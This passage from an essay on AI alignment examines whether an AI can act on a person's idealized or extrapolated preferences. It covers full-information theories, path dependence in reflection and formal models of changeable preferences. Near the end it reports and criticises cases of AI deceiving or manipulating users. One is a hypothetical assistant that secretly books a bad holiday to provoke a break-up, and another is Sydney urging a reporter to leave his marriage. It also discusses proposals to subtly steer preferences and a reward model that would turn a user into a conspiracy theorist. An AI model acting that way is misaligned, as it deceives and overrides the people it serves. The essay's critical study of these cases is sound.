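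If subjectivists relied on people's actual desires, they would have to say that it is good for someone who mistakes petrol for gin to drink it. If they idealize desires to avoid such answers, they seem to be adjusting the theory to fit a view of what is good that they already hold. Enoch considers the defence that people ordinarily try to imagine an option more fully when they aren't sure it would be good for them. He replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth to discover. He concedes that subjectivists are in a better position if they present idealized desires as a replacement for a partly confused idea of value. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that many of the leading defenders did this.

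Sobel also offers a reason for idealizing that doesn't need this concession. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers have the person clean their palate between samples, make sure they are equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first taste. Nobody needs to know or assume which flavour should win. The precautions help the person find out what each flavour tastes like, which is a fact about the ice cream and the taster and implies nothing about what is good. Information similarly helps people predict accurately what their options would be like. Sobel argues that without this information, people don't really want the option as it is. Someone who longs to marry their school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible, wants a marriage that isn't available.

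*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* defends Enoch's side against Sobel. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, finds a tension in rejecting misinformed desires at all, because doing so relies on a rational principle about what to desire, and orthodox followers of Hume say no such principles exist. *Normative Reasons* defends idealization by comparison with colour. Even if being red depends on how things look to people, it can depend on how they look under suitable conditions, such as daylight. It also argues that ordinary talk about reasons presupposes only that people can get things wrong, which subjectivists can account for without independent facts about value.

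Sobel's reply works for Alfred, probably for Denny, and for whatever part of the job decision depends on what a year off would be like, among other cases. It doesn't cover Harriet, who may know exactly how her co-worker's failure would feel. Whenever a procedure goes beyond forecasting and chooses between someone's attitudes, Enoch's question needs another answer.

One possible answer is to treat the procedure as a measurement rather than a definition. crazy88 and the co-author argue that coherent extrapolated volition, when applied to a single person, is a way for an AI to find out roughly what that person values, so it can be useful without giving a clear and correct answer in every case. On this view the procedure measures a person's values as a watch measures time, which gives a good reason to improve it. But then something other than the procedure's output must make the answer right,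 so what the person truly prefers can no longer be defined as the result of the deliberation.

### Comparing every life in one mind

An accurate forecast may be impossible. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable, and he still counts this among its serious problems in his later paper. Judging some lives arguably requires knowing what it is like to live them, and living one life can make a person unable to experience another properly. In Sobel's example, someone who had tried many of their possible first kisses could no longer experience the next one as a person who had never kissed anybody would.

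Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's version of the argument, contrasts choosing between ways of life with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating either flavour leaves a person's tastes as they were. But someone choosing between a life spent attending closely to other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them is also deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of person. Rosati concludes that an adviser able to appreciate both would be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Don Loeb, a third critic, stresses practical limits, such as the lifetimes it would take to learn enough.

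The most plausible remedy, Sobel thought, was amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. crazy88 and the co-author summarise his objections to this:

- Remembering a life after thousands of others may be very unlike living it.
- The process might drive the adviser mad.
- The adviser's outlook would keep changing, so its advice at one time could conflict with its advice at another.
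- Having known something close to perfection, the adviser might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might judge their own life after a severe brain injury.

They reply that no single adviser has to live all the lives. An AI could simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times and developing in different ways, and let them vote and trade in a parliament. That removes the need for amnesia and gives a way to combine conflicting advice. But no member could compare its own life with all the others, and if most possible lives would drive the person mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad. The proposal also leaves the fourth objection unanswered, though a commenter suggested that an adviser who knew how to reach its own level could recommend raising the actual person to it.

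Defenders can also question whether judging a life requires living it. Someone addicted to heroin may value it above everything else. Other people can know this without taking heroin, and taking it would probably not improve their judgement. A theory also doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. Some lives may be impossible to compare, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. These replies weaken the argument considerably for anyone who only wants help with a particular decision. They are less effective in defending a theory that defines a person's good by the adviser's verdict, because the theory would not determine which life is better for the person when the adviser couldn't compare them.

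Rosati separately objects that a better-informed self may lack authority over the actual person. Somebody who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would like it. Similarly, a person without much empathy may not care what a more empathetic adviser wants for them. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies that people's motives already include ideals about what kind of person to be, and that the theory can take those ideals into account. Rosati isn't sure how strong her objection is. Shemmer reports that she allows that an informed self could have authority if it still addressed the concerns that made the person want a better view.

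### Galaxy Joe

A mind with full information would need far more memory than a human brain has. Joe Carlsmith therefore imagines his informed self as "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns, computing something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe cautiously compares it to happiness and to abstract jazz, and says it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith imagines that he can create either this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. He is drawn to the puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be an enormous mistake.

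Carlsmith doesn't know whether galaxy Joe, a galaxy-sized mind that grew out of him, can see something precious or has become an alien that started out as Joe. He would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but that is no reassurance because he doubts the process itself. He also asks whether someone deciding to have their dog put down should consult a galaxy-sized mind that grew out of the dog. If that seems absurd, it's hard to say why human beings are different.

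A defender could reply that being hard to understand isn't evidence of error. Young children often can't see why adults would spend a whole evening talking, but they would be wrong to conclude that growing up had ruined those adults. Children can, however, check some of what adults tell them and find that it's true. Galaxy Joe could earn some trust in the same way, by correctly predicting which jobs Carlsmith would enjoy, but being right about facts wouldn't show that he still shared Carlsmith's values.

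Another reply, based on Railton's device, is to ask what galaxy Joe would want for someone with a human mind. His own tastes then don't matter, and he might recommend the puppies. This approach helps when someone is choosing a career. It helps less in Carlsmith's example, where the question is which world should exist and galaxy Joe has already given his advice.

### The self that never chooses

Even if the better-informed self were a familiar and trustworthy adviser, deferring to it would raise a problem that Carlsmith calls passivity, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a person should do whatever they would do with full information, and they now get full information. If they ask what they should do, the answer is whatever a fully informed version of them would do. But they are now that version, and they haven't decided yet. Someone who only tries to match an ideal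 version of themselves can't make the decision that the ideal version was supposed to make.

Carlsmith admits that the circle doesn't affect every theory. Desires can arise without anybody deciding to have them, so a theory based on what informed people would desire avoids the circle. But he thinks the point holds more widely, because people still have to decide how to respond to the fact that they would become a certain way under ideal conditions. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self and the process that produced it. People can take advice from any number of hypothetical selves and decide how much to listen to each.

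Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, expects most people to have many equally ideal selves. In Horne's example, Greenie wants good health, close relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. She might become a conservationist, a climate scientist, a green-technology investor or even an eco-terrorist, since nothing in subjectivist idealization rules that out. Horne considers letting these selves vote, but objects that real people couldn't work out the result and might not feel moved by it if they could. Horne instead makes the choice between selves part of the theory, so that a person should follow the ideal self they would choose to be if they knew about all of them. That self then acts as a trustee, using its own judgement on the person's behalf.

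One worry is that letting a person choose among their ideal selves gives the last word to the same badly informed self that made idealization necessary. Horne replies that every candidate is already informed and consistent, so the choice can be up to the person. Horne also expects nearly everyone to find at least one of their ideal selves appealing.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody is left to choose, but the choice is still hypothetical. A person can't survey all their ideal selves, so an AI would have to predict which one they would pick, and they would again be deferring to a decision they hadn't made. The AI could instead describe a few candidates and let the person actually choose, though only from a list the AI had drawn up.

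### Idealization at human size

Carlsmith puts more trust in a more limited adviser, imagined as a ghost of himself. The ghost can go anywhere in space and time, replay events with something changed, and take as long as it likes. It isn't much smarter than he is, can't modify its own mind, and understands nothing that he couldn't. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. For the person with the job, such a ghost could watch the year in the office, the year off and the search for new work, and report on each.

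Most of the objections have little force at this scale. The ghost compares three futures rather than every possible life. Seeing one may affect how it judges the next, but people deal with that whenever they compare two jobs they have held. As Norlin points out, Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require full information, and Rosati might accept one that required only as much as the person is capable of knowing. The ghost mostly makes forecasts, so Sobel's reply to Enoch applies to most of what it does. Its needs are close enough to the person's own that its advice requires little adjustment, and the person doesn't have to trust a radically different self. If the person treats its report as advice, they still make the decision themselves.

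The conflicts between values remain. The ghost might see that the father's approval would bring real happiness, and also that the person would go on wishing they didn't need it. Watching for longer wouldn't show whether the happiness or the wish should count for more.

A ghost of this kind also falls well short of simulated deliberation, which removes the limits on time and memory that get people stuck. Carlsmith imagines giving the ghost more freedom, so that it can copy itself, alter its own mind and found a civilisation. He is happy to defer to it at first, but his confidence fades as it becomes harder to understand. One reader of his essay suggested that people with less settled values should defer more, because they have a lot to gain from long reflection, while people with firm convictions could lose something they care about. Someone who has been stuck for ten years may well be unsure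 about their career and quite certain about their family, and a simulation that reconsidered everything at once would put both at risk.

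## Whether long deliberation has a single outcome

A person's deliberation could end in different places depending on how it went, though the phrase "*the* extrapolated preference" suggests a single outcome. People's values depend a good deal on what happens to them and when. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is into cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. They move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If they had met someone else that year, they might have developed quite different values, without making a mistake of fact or logic in either case.

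Deliberating for a thousand years, with time to read every book and meet every sort of person, wouldn't necessarily remove such accidents, because early experiences can change how a person responds to later ones. Someone who reads Seneca first may find a book about ambition shallow, while someone who reads the book about ambition first may find Seneca defeatist. Rereading both books won't necessarily make them agree. More time would remove the accidents if each experience instead added a fixed amount of support to one side of a question, because the total would then be the same in any order.

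### A toy model of reflection

Suppose that security and adventure share all the weight in a person's decisions, and let *p* be security's share. The odds in favour of security are *p*/(1 − *p*). In this model, each round of reflection squares the odds:

*p′ / (1 − p′) = (p / (1 − p))²*

The squaring represents how a stronger motive can attract more of a person's attention. Someone who leans towards security may think of more risks, take them more seriously and end up leaning further towards security. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, suggests a similar mechanism, in which a person grows more attached to their principles each time the principles fit everything they know so far.

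| Security's share at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.599 | 0.691 | 0.833 | 0.961 | 0.998 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.45 | 0.401 | 0.309 | 0.167 | 0.039 | 0.002 |

The model has three fixed points: all the weight on security, all of it on adventure, and an even split. The even split is unstable because each round roughly doubles any small departure from it. A person who starts at 0.501 is at 0.984 after ten rounds. Both of the people who began near the middle therefore become almost certain, and they move further apart as they reflect more. Someone who watched only one of them deliberate would see their view settle smoothly and might conclude that the person had found the answer.

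The order of arguments matters in the same way. Suppose the person starts at 0.5 and hears two equally strong arguments, one that doubles the odds for security and one that halves them, with a round of reflection after each. If the argument for security comes first, the odds go from 1 to 2, then to 4 after reflection, back to 2 after the other argument, and to 4 again after the second reflection. Security then has a share of 0.8. In the reverse order it has 0.2. After three more rounds of reflection, these shares are more than 0.9999 and less than 0.0001.

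These results depend on the assumption that each round squares the odds. If each round took the square root instead, every mixed starting point would move towards an even split, and the person who began at 0.55 would be at 0.502 after five rounds. The model also leaves out new facts. If facts favouring security doubled its odds after every squaring, the person who started at 0.45 would choose security too. But anyone who started with a security share below one third would still choose adventure, so steady evidence makes one outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. The model shows only that long reflection can magnify a small initial difference, and whether it does so in people is an empirical question.

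### When the order of arguments matters

List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, worked out exactly when order can reverse a conclusion, for someone who considers claims one at a time and lets earlier decisions constrain later ones. In List's example, a person is initially inclined to accept all of these claims:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
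- If so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime by young people.
- If so, it is justifiable.

Every step of the reasoning is valid whichever pair of claims the person starts with. If they start with the two claims about freedom, they conclude that national service is unjustifiable. They can still accept that it reduces crime, but must then deny that reducing crime justifies it. If they start with the two claims about crime, they conclude that national service is justifiable and eventually have to give up the claim that young people should be free to decide.

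List proved that two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a claim if and only if one consistent set of the person's initial views implies the claim and another implies its negation. So the order would never reverse a perfectly consistent person's verdict. Someone can consistently want both security and adventure, even if they can't have both. They become inconsistent when each want comes with a principle that settles what to do, such as "nobody should give up a steady income without another job" and "nobody should spend ten more years doing something they dislike". People who have argued with themselves for years have probably collected several such principles.

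More time doesn't help under List's rule, because the person never reopens an earlier decision. List mentions the opposite rule, under which the person revises older views to fit the newest one, but that gives the advantage to whatever comes last.

If a simulation ran the deliberation in 1,000 different orders and the person left the job in 700 of them, the 70% figure would depend on which orders the designer included, so it may not show how strong the case for leaving is. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) apply the theorem to one person's preferences and point out that a person might never follow some logically possible orders. Leaving those out seems reasonable, but it makes the result depend partly on the habits of thought that the simulation was supposed to improve on.

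### Simulated reflection

People who deliberate carefully do go back over earlier decisions. Philosophers call the usual method reflective equilibrium: a person adjusts their particular judgements and their general principles to each other until they fit. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated this with a formal model. Each simulated agent starts with some commitments, adopts a theory, and then revises each in turn to raise the score

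*Z = 0.55 × A + 0.35 × S + 0.10 × F*

where *A* is how well the theory accounts for the commitments, *S* is how much the theory explains with few principles, and *F* is how close the commitments remain to the original ones. When two revisions score equally well, the program follows both.

Freivogel ran 26,000 setups, each with seven sentences, randomly generated arguments connecting them and random initial commitments. In 13,621 of them, the agent reached at least one full equilibrium, meaning that its theory implied exactly its commitments and no other combination of theory and commitments scored higher. Of these, 10,440 (77%) had a single outcome. In the other 23%, the agent could reach different equilibria from the same initial commitments and arguments. Freivogel also compared pairs of agents with the same arguments but different initial commitments. Among 2,444 pairs in which each agent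 had a single outcome, 648 (27%) reached the same one.

In simulated deliberation, the 77% corresponds to rerunning one person's reflection from the same snapshot, and the 27% to starting from a different snapshot. Two snapshots of a real person would usually be more alike than two random sets of commitments, so 27% is probably too low. The 77% may be too high, because ties between equally good revisions are the only source of path dependence in the model, and Freivogel expects many more ties in realistic cases, which can easily involve over a hundred sentences.

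Some deliberations may never settle. *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026) had a language model repeatedly check and revise the data it had extracted from medical records. After ten rounds its answers were stable in 193 cases, but in 24 it kept revising, in one case switching back and forth between two descriptions of how far a tumour extended. This was a factual task, and the model is not a person, but people can also alternate between two conclusions, such as deciding every Sunday to leave a job and every Monday to stay. However long a simulation of such deliberation ran, its answer would depend on when somebody chose to stop it.

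### Choosing the procedure

Different procedures could also give different results, so someone has to choose one. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing and finds problems with each.

Full information is the most promising way to single out one outcome without reference to the person's attitudes, since someone who knew everything would have nothing left to learn from the world. But they could have learned it in different orders, and they would still have to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions. Carlsmith considers borrowing the standards that work in science, where simple theories are often true, but asks why those standards should apply where there is no independent truth to find. Whoever designs the procedure therefore makes value judgements. Freivogel's weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 came from a search for settings under which agents would reach full equilibria. That is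 a sensible way to choose weights for studying the method, but it gives nobody a reason to rely on them when deciding whether to leave their job.

The procedure for deliberating could be whichever one the person already endorses. But people are often as divided about which procedure to use as they are about the question itself, and their answers might vary with the weather or the last book they read. This approach also makes their views about procedures impossible to correct. Suppose someone endorses a method of reflection and then learns that it would make them stop caring about their oldest friend. They might reasonably doubt the method for that reason, but they can't if their earlier endorsement has already settled which method counts. Some people would also endorse procedures that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently misinformed.

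Using a person's idealized attitudes to choose the deliberation procedure is circular. Asking which procedure they would choose if they were better informed assumes some procedure for improving them, which is what they were trying to choose. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. One way out of the circle is to accept a procedure if the person who comes out of it approves of it. But this test is too easy to pass, because someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips could approve of the brainwashing afterward.

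This problem can also affect tests designed for AI systems. Among other constraints, Kanwal and Tran would require that a person still endorses the path that led to their current preferences, judging by the preferences they have at the time of evaluation. This test would detect an assistant whose user later regrets its influence, but on its own it would miss one that had changed the user's preferences so thoroughly that they no longer minded. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on when the evaluation takes place.

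Mixing actual and idealized attitudes leads to a regress. Ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years and check every step, but Carlsmith wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of copies to check the checkers. The regress matters less to someone who only wants better advice than they have now, because they can stop when more checking isn't worth the effort. But if the output is supposed to define what the person truly prefers, any stopping point becomes part of the definition.

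### Conflicts one level up

Meta-preferences can conflict too, so appealing to them may not settle the outcome. Suppose the person with the job, who wishes they cared less about their father's opinion, also wishes never to become someone who shrugs off their family. If the first wish prevails, they care less about his opinion and become independent, and their wish to stay loyal may weaken because it partly came from caring what he thinks. If the wish for loyalty prevails, they stay loyal and may come to regard their desire for independence as a selfish phase. In both cases, they end up content with who they have become.

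Each result is a fixed point. As *The self-unalignment problem* describes the difficulty, the conflict between two preferences has become a conflict between two combinations of preferences and meta-preferences. A third-level preference could decide between them, but the person might have two conflicting ones, or none. Armstrong's rule that a meta-preference may refer only to lower levels doesn't settle a conflict at the highest level the person has reached. His fixed weights would settle it, but the outcome would depend on how strongly the person happened to feel when the AI measured them.

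### Values that drift

A long deliberation also gives a person's values time to change for reasons that have little to do with good arguments. Gloor imagines an attractive setting for reflection, with a comfortable house, an AI adviser and the ability to run experiments on copies of oneself, but describes several ways it could go wrong. Years alone could make the person lonely or bored, but any companions would influence the conclusions. Nothing would be urgent while the outside world was paused, so someone whose values had formed in response to other people's suffering might lose the motivation behind them. A person who tried simulated pleasures might keep using them for centuries. The adviser's choice of words could also nudge the person in one direction. Gloor thinks these failures are avoidable in theory but might be hard to prevent in practice.

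It is hard to say which changes are failures. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but would call it an insight afterwards. One possible test is whether the same technique could have persuaded them of anything, which would count against the technique. But this test would also count against the way people become attached to whichever town they grew up in, which few would call brainwashing. Other influences may work only because of their particular content, and the test would miss those.

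Drift also makes agreement between runs less reassuring. Suppose each simulated year carries a one in a thousand chance of a change the person would never reverse, such as entering the pleasure simulation for good. After 1,000 years, 63% of runs have made that change, and after 5,000 years more than 99% have. The runs then agree almost perfectly, but only because nearly all of them have made the same irreversible change. Shorter deliberations would disagree more but might be more faithful to the person.

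### Living with many outcomes

Despite these arguments, a given person's reflection might still converge. Carlsmith allows that many procedures might lead to roughly the same conclusions, barring obvious missteps. Even if they don't, a person's idealized selves could agree on enough to be useful. Few of them would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so the person can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. The person with the job might reject leaving without notice in every run, and in most runs might conclude that ten more years of indecision would be worse than either staying or going.

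Freivogel's simulations give this reply some support. In a further test, the program tried every possible set of starting commitments in each of 30 collections of arguments. Typically, about 870 of the 2,186 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and together they reached only about 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore ruled out a great deal, but it left no common core, since every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. Agreement on the essentials is more likely when all the runs start from one person's commitments. Only 8 of 30,879 individual simulations branched widely enough to cover both sides of every question.

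Charlie Steiner doesn't see multiple fixed points as a defect. In a comment on *The self-unalignment problem*, Steiner wrote that it now seemed "wild to expect otherwise", because there are many ways to model a person as having preferences. Any process presented as finding a unique answer must favour one of those ways somewhere. Steiner thinks many of the fixed points are good but none is uniquely right, so people should build a reasoning process they find trustworthy by their own standards and accept its conclusions. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes a similar position when it contrasts its approach with Yudkowsky's. Its approach doesn't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint, and aims at more immediate and varied goals.

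Kulveit replied that the worry was people setting up a process they don't understand and ending up somewhere bad, not really the number of fixed points. Kulveit would expect reasonable results from humans deliberating in a box for thousands of years, because people have some idea of how human deliberation goes, but would not trust a series of increasingly powerful language models that deliberated for the equivalent of thousands of years and decided how to train their successors. Steiner accepted this. The two positions are compatible because a process can have many good outcomes and still be unsafe to start if nobody can tell whether it also has terrible ones.

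In a February 2025 comment, Kulveit applied the worry to repeated amplification, in which AI helpers extend a person's judgement, a new AI learns to imitate the result, and the cycle begins again. Kulveit expects that an incoherent bundle of conflicting values could end up almost anywhere after this, including in very bad places. Kulveit mentioned a reviewer's fear that a clever enough philosopher could lead people from their own values to the conclusion that seagulls should peck out their eyes. Kulveit also conceded that existing AIs already extrapolate values a good deal, with results that sometimes seem surprisingly sane, so people may be lucky or more of morality may converge than expected. Someone replied that extrapolated values probably could end up anywhere, but that people could just tell an AI not to follow them to conclusions like the one about the seagulls. This would exclude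 only the outcomes people thought to mention, and they might overlook a quieter change, such as ceasing to care about their friends.

### What people with convictions stand to lose

Some people would trust a long deliberation even if it might not have a single outcome. They reason that if careful procedures converge, anyone who keeps their present views will miss the right answer, and if they don't converge, no outcome has a better claim than the others, so deferring loses nothing. Gloor argues that deferring loses nothing in the second case only for people who are undecided.

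Suppose someone is certain that their family should come before their career, but deliberation would overturn this conviction. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that all careful procedures would agree on putting career first, and a 70% chance that the result would depend on the order of deliberation. Acting on a conclusion that all the procedures share is worth 10, as is acting on a firm conviction when there is no such conclusion. Anything else is worth 0. Deferring to the result then has an expected value of 3, compared with 7 for keeping the conviction. For someone with no view about family and career, deferring is still worth 3, and it doesn't require them to give up a conviction.

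The calculation assumes that the two gains are of the same kind, and Gloor defends this with a comparison. "Athletic fitness" can mean a marathon runner's fitness or a sprinter's. A committed marathon runner who learns that neither meaning is more correct has no reason to stop training for marathons, because the goal was worth pursuing for its appeal to the runner. Gloor thinks a moral conviction likewise matters to a person because they find it worth organising their life around, whether or not every other careful thinker would come to share it.

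Present convictions are also path-dependent. A person might care less about family if they had read different books at twenty. This is a reason to hold convictions less firmly, but it doesn't favour the result of a long deliberation, which would also depend on chance. Gloor still recommends staying at least moderately open-minded, because most people regard many past changes in moral attitudes as progress and nobody can be sure of having seen all the options.

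Gloor also describes more conservative kinds of reflection, which protect a person's existing convictions and explore the questions they are unsure about. The person with the job could keep their commitment to their family fixed and reconsider only their career in the simulation. They would have to decide what to protect beforehand, with only the wisdom they have now. But Gloor points out that designing any long reflection requires judgements of that kind, about companions, advisers, experiments and when to stop. Someone competent to make those choices is arguably also competent to decide to keep their commitment to their family fixed, and they probably know much more about their family than about how to design a long reflection.

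## Whether an AI may act on the outcome against the person's present wishes

*The self-unalignment problem* describes a user who asks an assistant for a nice holiday destination for themselves and their partner. Before answering, the assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue. It works out that the user remains in the relationship only out of fear of living alone, that staying with a friend would get them over the fear, and that they would prefer someone less selfish. It concludes that the user wants to break up, so it books a horrible destination to start a conflict.

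The assistant may have predicted badly, or aggregated badly by giving too little weight to an attachment it had dismissed as unhealthy. It also acted without asking. Even if the prediction and aggregation were faultless, and the user really would decide after years of thought, by their own standards, to end the relationship, the booking still looks wrong. Wanting a relationship to end is different from wanting someone to trick you into ending it, and the simulated user might well have preferred an honest conversation. The real user also hasn't had any of the thoughts that led to the conclusion, so they would go through the break-up without the reasons for it.

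A fuller simulation could include the user's preference for honesty, and asking first would catch many errors. But if catching errors were the only reason to ask, a good enough assistant could stop asking. One reader of Kulveit and Hadshar gave another reason, that people value thinking and arguing about their values. On that view, an AI should leave such decisions to people because people value making them, even when it could predict the result. The assistant then took away the user's chance to think the decision through, even if it was right about the relationship.

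Microsoft's chatbot Sydney did something similar in 2023, when it declared its love for a New York Times reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the reporter presumably wanted to stay with his wife but also wanted a shocking story, which Sydney gave him. This was creepy, but Sydney made its case openly, and the reporter was able to ignore it.

### When the person says no

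An AI could be equally open about an extrapolated preference. Armstrong's research agenda describes a likely result, which it leaves as an unsolved problem. The AI says "this is what you really prefer", and the person almost inevitably answers no. Armstrong thinks nearly everyone has at least a weak tendency to reject values that someone else imposes on them, whatever the values are, so the person may say no without disagreeing with the content. If the AI counts this tendency among the person's preferences, its synthesis of those preferences includes a preference against its own output.

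Armstrong suggests that the AI could produce a first version of the person's extrapolated preferences and refine it with them. He also suggests that, if people were confident the result was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. When a reader asked why anyone would want that, Armstrong replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that someone told their true preferences would probably insist on a subtly different set. The reader proposed letting the person overrule the AI and learn from what happened, and warned that a person who discovered the manipulation would rebel more and trust the AI less.

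The steering is also hard to justify on Armstrong's own view, because his method constructs a utility function, with a few arbitrary choices, instead of discovering an existing one. Another reader concluded that once designers have fixed the procedure and the model of the person, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check itself against. A person who insists on a slightly different set is therefore not wrong about a fact, and may just be making one of the arbitrary choices differently. They seem at least as entitled to make that choice as the designer is. The person's agreement also couldn't confirm that the AI was right if the AI had steered them into it.

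### The rational agent inside

Economists have argued about a similar practice. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and use that choice as the measure of what is good for the person. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the "nudge", compare people's decisions with the ones they would make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Simulated deliberation tries to model a person close to this description.

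Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Removing the errors yields consistent preferences only if some error-free reasoning produces them, and the economists who rely on such reasoning don't explain how it works. The students' prices look irrational as a pair, but we can't tell from that which price is the mistake.

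The natural candidate for the inner agent is the slow, reflective system that some psychologists contrast with a fast, automatic one. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later and seems to help when the fast one has difficulty, so they see no obvious reason to expect it to make all of a person's decisions by itself.

They test the idea on an ordinary man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. He knows exactly how much the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. There is no known rule for weighing one against the other, so his reasoning may not settle the choice. Like Joe, he is still drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and choosing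 it would not violate any principle of sound reasoning. If rationality somehow required him to rank the two, he might have to invent a ranking, and it would be odd to call that Joe's true preference.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, once found that two of his own preferences together broke his axioms. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. When he redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, he saw that both choices depended on whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he reversed the second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think that his line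 of reflection led to the only correct answer. Reversing the first choice would also have satisfied the axioms. Savage could decide which choice to reverse because the preferences were his, but an AI that changed one of them without asking him would have needed some other reason for changing that one.

Hausman responded to the critique, and the critics' reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, tries to do without the inner agent. It bases purification on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of on the quality of the reasoning that produced them. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but Savage's case shows that attitudes can often be made to fit together in more than one way.

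Infante and colleagues do accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model without claiming that the patient actually held the adjusted preferences. An AI could use a simulated deliberation in the same way when a decision is urgent and it can't reach the person, but this wouldn't justify overruling a person who is awake and says no.

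### Preferences that an AI can change

Steering is possible because what an AI does can change what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build this into the standard mathematical model of an AI's decisions. A person is always in some cognitive state *θ*, which covers their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgement. The function

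*R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)*

gives the value that a person in state *θ* places on the AI taking action *a* in situation *s* and bringing about *s′*. A second function,

*T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*

gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state. The same event can therefore get different scores from different versions of one person. If no way of acting is best by the standards of every version the person could become, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

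In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. Before he becomes a believer, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Afterward, he scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, exposing him totals −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, exposing him totals 100, and leaving him alone totals 30. The AI will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it has at least three steps.

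Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One forbids any influence on the person, and another is limited to one step ahead. Both make the AI less useful, and the second can still reward harmful influence. The other six differ in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Can reward changing the person so that they are easier to please |
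| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in what they wanted then, even if they change their mind |
| The person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping them to do better than that |
| One privileged version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version they could become | Often permits only inaction |

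Coherent extrapolated volition is one example of an objective that privileges one version of a person, and simulated deliberation is another. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if the chosen version leads to good behaviour, but acting on even a well-chosen version's preferences can make the real person miserable. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI motivates him to become one, he will hate the life and lose the ambition that the AI was acting on. Similarly, a simulated self might recommend leaving the job when the real person would soon want it back.

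In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, including when she is tired. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but a general rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues note that a fuller description of the two cases could include whatever makes the difference, though they expect that getting all of that from people would be very hard. An AI that uses only a table of motives and scores would have this problem too.

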